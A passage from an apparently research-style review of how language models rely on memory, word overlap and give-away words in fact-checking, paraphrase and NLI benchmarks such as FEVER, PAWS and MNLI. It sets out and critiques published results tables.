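| Always SUPPORTS | about 50% | 0% | 0% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% | 39% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9% | 60.0% | 83.5% | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 95.5% | 27% | 4% |
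| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 98.3% | 20% | 1% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, but their own figures make that comparison hard to defend. Four of the five models lost over half of their correct verdicts after one round, and all five had lost at least two thirds by the end, when Gemini and the larger Qwen almost always abstained.

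Some of the verdicts that survived the first round may also have been justified by evidence still in the text. Wikipedia pages repeat information, and FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle a claim but didn't mark every sentence that could settle it. The program deletes only what the model cites, and Llama cited 69% of the annotated evidence. For about 7% of the claims, it gave the right label without citing any annotated sentence, so all the annotated evidence was still there when the program asked again. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that leftover evidence makes it hard to tell whether a model is using evidence or recall. The steady decline over later rounds fits this explanation, since an answer purely from memory should be as likely to survive the fourth round as the first.

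If a model's verdict stays the same after every deletion, this shows that the model did not need the deleted evidence, but not that it ignored the evidence when it was present. Someone who already knows that Queen is a British band will give the same answer before and after reading that fact in the evidence.

Deng and colleagues also found that, as they deleted sentences from the evidence, Llama's internal representation of the task moved towards the one it had when given only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. They interpret this as a return to memory. But deleting sentences also makes the prompt more like one with no evidence, so the representation would probably move somewhat in that direction even if Llama were not relying more on memory.

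Only a narrower version of their conclusion holds. Some models, particularly Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, often give a verdict when the correct answer is that the evidence is missing. An accuracy of 87% on FEVER would not reveal this.

### Training a model to notice missing evidence

Fine-tuning made the problem much worse. After Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER in the usual way, its accuracy rose to 96.2%, but its Immediate Sensitivity fell to 10.75%. It still gave the original label for about 86% of the claims, both after one round of deletions and after four.

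The training data explains much of this. Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's NEI claims because those have no annotated evidence, so every training example was labelled SUPPORTS or REFUTES. Training therefore did not reward abstaining, regardless of what the model had memorized. Fine-tuning also exposed the model to the phrases that give away the label. RoBERTa had reached 79.1% on two-label FEVER from the claims alone, so wording could account for many of the verdicts that Deng and colleagues attribute to parametric knowledge.

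Their alternative, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), trains the model on each claim twice. With all the sentences present, the target is the correct label and its evidence. With the evidence deleted, the target is NEI and no evidence. The loss adds the two parts:

L = −log P(label, evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P(NEI, no evidence | claim, remaining sentences)

The second part is fair only if the remaining sentences do not show whether the claim is true. Three other language models therefore searched each text for supporting sentences that the annotators had not marked, and REAL added those that a majority of the models found.

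The next table compares the two kinds of training. Both models learned only from FEVER, and the test claims again exclude NEI.

| Test data | Constant answer | Usual training, accuracy | Usual training, Immediate Sensitivity | REAL, accuracy | REAL, Immediate Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | about 50% | 96.2% | 10.8% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| SciFact | not reported | 90.0% | 9.8% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
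| Climate-FEVER | about 72% | 84.5% | 3.9% | 74.9% | 95.6% |
| Check-COVID | not reported | 87.9% | 9.2% | 88.9% | 92.6% |

REAL's sensitivity carries over to scientific and medical claims, so the model has learned more than a peculiarity of FEVER. Accuracy drops only slightly except on Climate-FEVER, where it falls by almost ten points and is barely higher than always giving the same answer would achieve. The evidence in Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from different sources, and the model may be abstaining when it should not.

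The gap between 10.8% and 99.1% shows that a model can learn to abstain if its training includes examples of abstaining. This agrees with earlier work on incomplete evidence using BERT and similar models. The gap does not show how much REAL reduces reliance on memory. Measuring that would require comparing REAL with a model that had also learned to answer NEI, for instance from FEVER's own NEI claims with related passages attached.

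A model could also pass the test without following the evidence. If it answered NEI whenever no sentence dealt with the claim, and otherwise answered from memory, it would switch every verdict to NEI once the relevant sentences were removed and score close to 100% on all three metrics. A test can catch such a model only by changing the content of the evidence, as FEVER Symmetric does.

### When abstaining is the mistake

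A metric that rewards abstaining can also favour a model that abstains too often. A program that always answered NEI would score 0% accuracy on these claims but a perfect Ideal Offset of 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite comes close to this on Climate-FEVER, with an Ideal Offset of 94.1% and an initial accuracy of 48.6%, far below the 72% from always giving the most common label.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* documents this opposite failure in a system built on a model with nine billion parameters. In the easier of its two settings, where the system searched small collections of annotated evidence, it answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite label. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33 and gave definite verdicts on the other 18, but the system's safety rules overturned those verdicts.

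In one case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but according to the evidence it does honour them. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but gave "supported" as its verdict. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no supporting passage was found. On AVeriTeC, such rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that always answering "refuted" would score.

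### When the evidence contradicts memory

A model that answers only from memory scores 50% on FEVER Symmetric. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report results for three language models on this set in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*. They give the set's size as 1,420 pairs, which matches the development and test parts of version 0.2 combined. Their method, ACPS, samples several short lines of reasoning, groups similar ones and takes a weighted vote over twelve answers.

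| Method | Ministral-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 29.4% | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 31.6% | 52.5% | 47.1% |
| ACPS | 60.0% | 65.2% | 79.5% |

The low scores are poor evidence that the models rely on memory. Memory alone would give 50%, so something else must explain the 29.4%. The models may have answered NEI or used a format that the scoring program did not recognise. A single run over 1,420 pairs also cannot produce 29.41% or 45.82%, so these figures must be averages over several runs or cover a different number of pairs.

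*Causal Prompting* (2024) gives another reason for doubt. With worked examples in the prompt, a LLaMA3 model scored 90.0% on ordinary FEVER and 76.0% on a human-written adversarial version. If that version is FEVER Symmetric, as the paper's discussion of such tests suggests, the model scored 30 points higher than the closely related Llama model that Li and colleagues tested with the same kind of prompt. The 14-point drop from ordinary FEVER would then be a more believable estimate of the difficulty, although it may also reflect a change in the number of labels.

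These models are small or old. No results on FEVER Symmetric or from Fact-Ablated Evaluation appear to have been published for the leading models of late 2026. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) tested some more recent models on related data, using complex claims from HoVer and FEVEROUS. OpenAI's o3 scored 65.0% and GPT-4o 51.0%. Giving the same answer to every claim would score 50% if the two labels were equally common. The benchmark neither removes nor alters the evidence, so its scores can't show whether a model relied on the evidence or on memory.

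Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested conflicts between memory and evidence more directly in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They asked seven models about each real claim several times without evidence, and counted an answer as confident if it was the same every time. If the answer was right, they then gave the model false evidence that GPT-4o had written by altering the real evidence. If it was wrong, they gave the model the real evidence. The table covers only confident answers.

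| Model | Kept a right answer despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong answer given true evidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all evidence | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Follows all evidence | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 26.4% | 98 |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% | 92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% | 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 24.7% | 65 |
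| Llama3-8B | 30.0% | 30.8% | 61 |

A sum above 100 means that true evidence changed the model's answer more often than false evidence did. Only DeepSeek-V3 scored clearly above 100. The other models' low sums may exaggerate their weakness, because GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict the original, while real evidence often settles a claim less directly.

Llama3-8B abandoned 70% of its confident correct answers when the evidence contradicted them. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive to deleted evidence of the off-the-shelf models that Deng and colleagues tested. The two experiments used different claims, but together they suggest that a model can rely on memory when evidence is missing and still follow evidence that contradicts its memory.

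### When a verifier should use what it remembers

Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps a correct answer despite false evidence. The same behavior is an error on FEVER Symmetric, because FEVER's labels depend only on the supplied text.

The same rule makes sense outside the benchmark whenever a reader will rely on the cited source. If a system answers from memory and then cites a sentence that does not support its verdict, the reader cannot check what the verdict was based on. Stored facts also go out of date, as the claim about Simona Halep and Wimbledon did.

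Stored knowledge is useful when the aim is to find out whether a claim is true, because search results can be false, irrelevant or missing, and a model that remembers the facts may notice that a source is unreliable. Using memory also takes little computing time. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a small classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's internal representations. Its AUC of 77.7% matched that of the same model with web search, and it took about a twentieth of the computing time.

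Deciding automatically when to trust memory is still difficult. Sun and colleagues propose sampling several answers with and without the evidence, and using the answer from memory only when it is sufficiently more stable. When they presented each claim once with true evidence and once with false evidence, this method was right 57% to 63% of the time across six models, while always following the evidence would score 50%. But Qwen3-32B, which scored 63% with the method, judged 88% of the claims correctly from memory alone in their main experiment. If the two sets of claims are similar, the model would have done better by ignoring the evidence.

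A verifier could report the verdict that the text supports and add a warning when its answer without the text is different, rather than merging the two sources into one answer. For the Halep claim, an editor would then see that the current page refutes it and that the model's stored information may be outdated.

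## Do large language models still rely on word overlap and give-away words?

A prompted large language model is less likely than a fine-tuned one to have learned either cue from a benchmark's labels, but it may have picked up similar habits from the rest of its training text. Researchers have looked for these habits mainly with PAWS and NLI datasets.

### GPT-3 with sixteen examples

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, put 16 random QQP training pairs in a prompt and tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on QQP and PAWS. Their main model was code-davinci-002. Their scores for fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa match those Tu and colleagues reported for the 677 PAWS-QQP development pairs, so the table uses that set's baselines.

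| Model | QQP examples | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | none | 37% | about 28% |
| Always "no" | none | 63% | about 72% |
| BERT, large version | full training set | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, large version | full training set | 89.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 16 | 83.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 4 | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-3, text-davinci-001 | 16 | 72.4% | 42.4% |
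| GPT-3, text-curie-001 | 16 | 40.1% | 32.1% |

On PAWS, the main version with 16 examples scored less than two points higher than always answering "no" would, a difference within the margin of error. But it clearly did not follow the overlap rule. To reach 73.7%, it must have rejected at least 63% of the non-paraphrases, even if it got every paraphrase right, whereas ordinary BERT rejects about 10%. With four examples, it beat always answering "no" by about eight points, which is better evidence that it could tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases.

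Going from 4 examples to 16 raised the QQP score and lowered the PAWS score. The extra examples may have started to teach the model the overlap correlation, or they may just have made it more likely to answer "yes". Prompting alone doesn't prevent the shortcut, since text-davinci-001 did about as badly on PAWS as BERT, and the small text-curie-001 scored close to what it would have scored by always answering "yes" on both tests.

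Si and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 16 examples from MNLI. GPT-3 averaged 75.3% on HANS, where always giving the same answer scores 50%, but its scores differed widely across the three parts of HANS. One of the narrower rules treats any unbroken stretch of the premise as true, so a model following it would infer "The judge slept" from "The lawyer near the judge slept". The other treats any complete clause in the premise as true, so a model following it would infer "The judge slept" from "If the judge slept, the lawyer left".

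| Rule that HANS targets | Correct when the answer is entailment | Correct when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 100% | 0% |
| All words shared | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | 84.0% | 53.7% |
| Complete clause of the premise | 87.2% | 42.2% |

GPT-3 had almost no trouble with the pairs that test the general overlap rule, on which BERT had scored 95% when the inference was true and 16% when it was false. On the clause pairs, GPT-3 still accepted more than half of the false inferences. Si and colleagues suspect that this bias came from pretraining, because the 16 examples in the prompt were unlikely to have taught it.

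### Current language models on PAWS

In 2024, *PARAPHRASUS* tested a much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, on the 14,000 PAWS-X test pairs in seven languages. The model had to answer yes or no when asked whether two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content".

| Wording of the question | No examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
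| Always "no" | 56% | 56% |
| "paraphrases" | 55.3% | 61.0% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| "expressing the same content" | 61.9% | 66.8% |

Some of the improvement came from answering "no" more often. On a separate set of simple sentence pairs that were all paraphrases, 9.0% were rejected with the first wording and no examples, compared with 50.9% with the third wording and examples.

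XLM-R, a smaller multilingual model, scored 84.8% on PAWS-X after fine-tuning on the English PAWS data, higher than Llama. But it was worse at rejecting ordinary non-paraphrases. On a set of non-paraphrase pairs that people had rated at most 3 out of 5 for similarity, XLM-R wrongly labelled 46.6% as paraphrases, while Llama mislabelled at most 12.9%.

Other small models did little better than Llama. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives scores of 54% to 72% for twelve instruction-tuned models on a Spanish paraphrasing test. If that test is PAWS-X, as it usually is in the evaluation software used, always answering "no" would score about 55%.

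Some models of similar size do far better. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested open models on English PAWS-X pairs selected so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had about the same proportion of shared words. (This paper is separate from Deng and colleagues' work on deleted evidence.) The measure is AUC, which does not depend on how readily a model answers "yes". Word overlap alone scored between 0.47 and 0.55.

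Deng first asked each model for a yes-or-no verdict without giving it any examples. In a second test, Deng put both sentences in one prompt and trained a probe on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. In a third test, Deng gave the probe two internal states, one from each sentence processed on its own.

| Model | Verdict | Probe, sentences together | Probe, sentences separately |
|---|---|---|---|
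| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Llama 3's low verdict score is consistent with the results in *PARAPHRASUS*. But a probe of the model's internal state could separate most of the pairs, so a wrong verdict doesn't prove that the model processed only the shared words. When Deng replaced the second sentence with a random one, the probe's AUC fell to about 0.5, so the probe depended on how the two sentences relate.

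That relation could still be something simpler than meaning. PAWS-X comes from PAWS-Wiki, so the probe may have learned only to recognise word swaps, and matching the share of shared words does not remove this cue. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) reports that BLEU, which counts shared word sequences and ignores meaning, reaches an AUC of 0.705 on the ordinary English PAWS-X test.

Deng's best answer to this objection is a probe trained only on QQP. On PAWS it scored 0.83 and 0.85 with two Qwen models, well above BLEU's score, but only 0.72 and 0.70 with Llama and Mistral. Deng did no training on PAWS to get the Qwen verdicts, but the models may already have seen its pairs, because PAWS has been public since 2019 and Qwen's developers have not published their training data.

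No PAWS or PAWS-X scores appear to have been published for the leading language models of late 2026. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) tests newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four tasks that involve comparing two texts, but not on PAWS-X. Given the Qwen2.5 results, the strongest current models are unlikely to label nearly every swapped pair a paraphrase, as BERT did.

### Models that encode each sentence separately

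Search engines and duplicate-question detectors often use sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts each sentence separately into a list of numbers, and a program then measures how similar two lists are. This makes searching fast, because the program can store the lists for millions of sentences in advance. But the model never compares "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York" directly, so the program can tell them apart only if their lists differ enough.

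On 900 English pairs matched for word overlap, most of the 19 embedding models that Deng tested had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.65, where chance is 0.5, and the best reached 0.70. Deng also tested six rerankers, which read both sentences together and are normally used to reorder search results. Three from one family scored 0.89 to 0.94, while the other three scored 0.55 to 0.64. Reading the sentences together is evidently not enough if a model has learned only to judge whether two texts are relevant to each other.

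Newer embedding models have barely improved on PAWS-X, a task in the MTEB collection of embedding tests. MTEB normally scores such tasks by average precision. On that measure, a random ranking would score about 45, the percentage of pairs that are paraphrases. Google's larger embedding model scored 59.99 in *Gemini Embedding* (2025) and 61.22 in *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026). Its smaller one scored 57.73 in *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) and 56.38 in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026). The newer Gemini model scored above 95 on three other sets of paraphrases, but *Gemini Embedding 2* does not give the percentage of paraphrases in those sets.

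Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found the same weakness without using PAWS. They took a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence with similar words but a different meaning. A model succeeded if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer together than either was to the third, which would happen a third of the time by chance. Two recent embedding models were nearly perfect when the third sentence named a different person or thing. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did something to whom. PAWS swaps often change relations.

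Fine-tuning can correct the PAWS errors, but it can also make models worse on other sentence pairs. Deng trained three small embedding models on PAWS-X, which raised their AUC on it to between 0.87 and 0.93. Their AUC on overlap-matched QQP pairs fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74, and their correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from 0.87–0.90 to about 0.61. The training had led them to discount wording that is good evidence in ordinary sentences.

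Deng simulated a question-answering service with a database of PAWS sentences, some of which had a word-swapped twin. When the correct match had a twin, an embedding model ranked the right sentence first 46.8% of the time, about as often as choosing between the twins at random. Adding a yes-or-no check by Qwen2.5-7B raised this to 90.3%. But when the database held ordinary Quora questions, the embedding model was right 86.2% of the time, and ranking with a probe trained on PAWS instead lowered this to 42.7%. Most real questions have no word-swapped twin, so overlap remains a useful way to find candidates.

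### Taking the nouns out

The most recent evidence on give-away words comes from NLI. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed whole classes of words from test pairs and measured how well eight language models still performed. For example, removing the nouns from "Two dogs are running through a field" and "The dogs are not moving" leaves "Two are running through a" and "The are not moving". A reader can no longer tell what either sentence is about, but "not" remains, and in MNLI it often signals a contradiction.

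They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (accuracy on altered pairs − chance) / (accuracy on intact pairs − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3%. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8% on intact pairs and 72.8% on pairs without nouns, so it kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy (R = 100 × 39.5/54.5).

Damaged sentences also push some models towards a single answer. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87% of MNLI pairs. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score before picking the highest, where a model's answer probabilities were available. This raised DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22% to 49%. They could not do this for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, so those models' scores may be too low.

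| System | MNLI, intact | R on MNLI without nouns | ANLI, intact | R on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | about 35% | about 0% | about 33% | about 0% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
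| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasons before answering | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every system that answered directly kept more on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which has fewer such cues (14% to 29%). Model size made little difference, since the two OLMo models kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

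Grok 4.7, which writes out its reasoning before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This exception is only weak evidence that reasoning changes the pattern, because Grok answered just 400 items per task. Its R on MNLI has a standard error of over six points, and its 5-point gap between the two tasks is not clearly different from Mistral's 13-point gap.

### Dataset cues or memorised test items

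MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognised its test items even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. When the word did not appear elsewhere in the item, the model recovered it about as often for ANLI as for MNLI.
- They measured how probable two models found the rarest words in each item. OLMo 3 32B found those in two of ANLI's three parts the least surprising, while Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.
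- They searched OLMo's public training data for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 72% and 71% of the premises in those two parts of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia, but only 21% of MNLI's premises.

Models did not keep more of their performance on ANLI, as they should have if exposure made them robust. Within each dataset, they also did no better on altered items whose premises appeared in the training data than on other altered items. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, and about 4 would be expected by chance. The search for premises could find only exact copies, and it used OLMo 2's training data because an index for OLMo 3 was not yet available. The hosted models' training data are secret, so these checks cannot rule out memorisation by those models.

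If models rely on give-away words, removing those words should hurt them more on items that can be solved from such words. A simple classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on MNLI hypotheses alone scored 54.3%, and they called the items it got right "easy". When they removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on the others. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", it lost more on easy items than on the others. Both OLMo models and Qwen3.8-27B showed this reversal, but the hosted models showed no consistent effect on MNLI.

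Results for individual word classes suggest that the models rely on negation in particular. Adding adverbs, which include "not" and "never", back to the nouns and verbs raised the four open models' R by 19 to 24 points on MNLI but by only 1 to 5 on ANLI. Adding adjectives instead raised R by 16 to 19 points on MNLI and 5 to 15 on ANLI.

### New items with and without the cues

To rule out memorisation directly, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. For 168 items, the models followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and for 148 they had to avoid MNLI's best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items pair sentences from different versions of new articles. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only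 the items for which every volunteer chose the intended label.

The classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones, where guessing would score about 33%. The table's other columns give R.

| Model | Cue-free items, intact accuracy | No nouns, MNLI-style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI-style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
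|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 33% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0% | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6% | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0% | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6% | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2% | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
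| Grok 4.7 | 93.9% | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the other style when the nouns were missing. No model could have memorised these items, so the style of the hypotheses is a better explanation than memorisation. However, the gaps for DeepSeek and Grok are small for sets of this size, and the two styles also differ in other ways, such as length.

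The reversal in the last two columns is weaker evidence for a shortcut. About 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contain a negation, and deleting "not" changes the meaning of the hypothesis. A model that read such a sentence correctly would also change its answer. The result with nouns removed does not have this problem, because the negations are still there.

These experiments show how models handle damaged sentences, where they may use cues only because they have nothing better to go on. On the intact cue-free items, all eight models scored 93% to 98%. The hypothesis-only classifier scored only 41.9% on the same items, so the known cues cannot explain the models' scores, and the models must have compared the hypothesis with the premise. The items were fairly easy, because the researchers had discarded any that volunteers disputed. The researchers also did not control for word overlap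 between the two sentences, so overlap could account for part of the accuracy.

### From NLI to FEVER and QQP

Negations are the strongest cues in FEVER too, so a prompted model might tend to label a claim containing "did not" as REFUTES when the evidence is missing or hard to interpret. The NLI results make this plausible but do not prove it, because a model can also classify claims about real people or places using facts learned in training.

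Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also removed the evidence from yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. A classifier given only the questions scored 64.5%, just below the 64.9% for always giving the more common answer, so the wording revealed almost nothing about the answers. Yet five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC without the evidence, probably because they had already learned the biomedical facts.

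The evidence for QQP is even less direct. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis included QQP in their set-up but reported no scores for it. The closest current result is from Deng, who used QQP pairs matched for word overlap. Probes that read both questions together scored 0.88 to 0.91 with models of at least three billion parameters, while probes that used separate encodings of the two questions scored 0.72 to 0.77.

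Deng then built a stricter set in which each first question appears once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate that shares about as many words. As with the claims in FEVER Symmetric, the first question alone cannot predict the label. Scores from encoding the questions separately fell to 0.55–0.60, so much of their earlier success may have come from cues in single questions, such as how often a question recurs in QQP. When the models read both questions together, scores were still 0.80–0.83, compared with 0.52 for word overlap alone. The models' internal states therefore contain information about whether two questions match beyond how many words they share. However, these scores come from trained probes, and the results for Llama 3 and Mistral on PAWS show that a model's own answers can be much worse.
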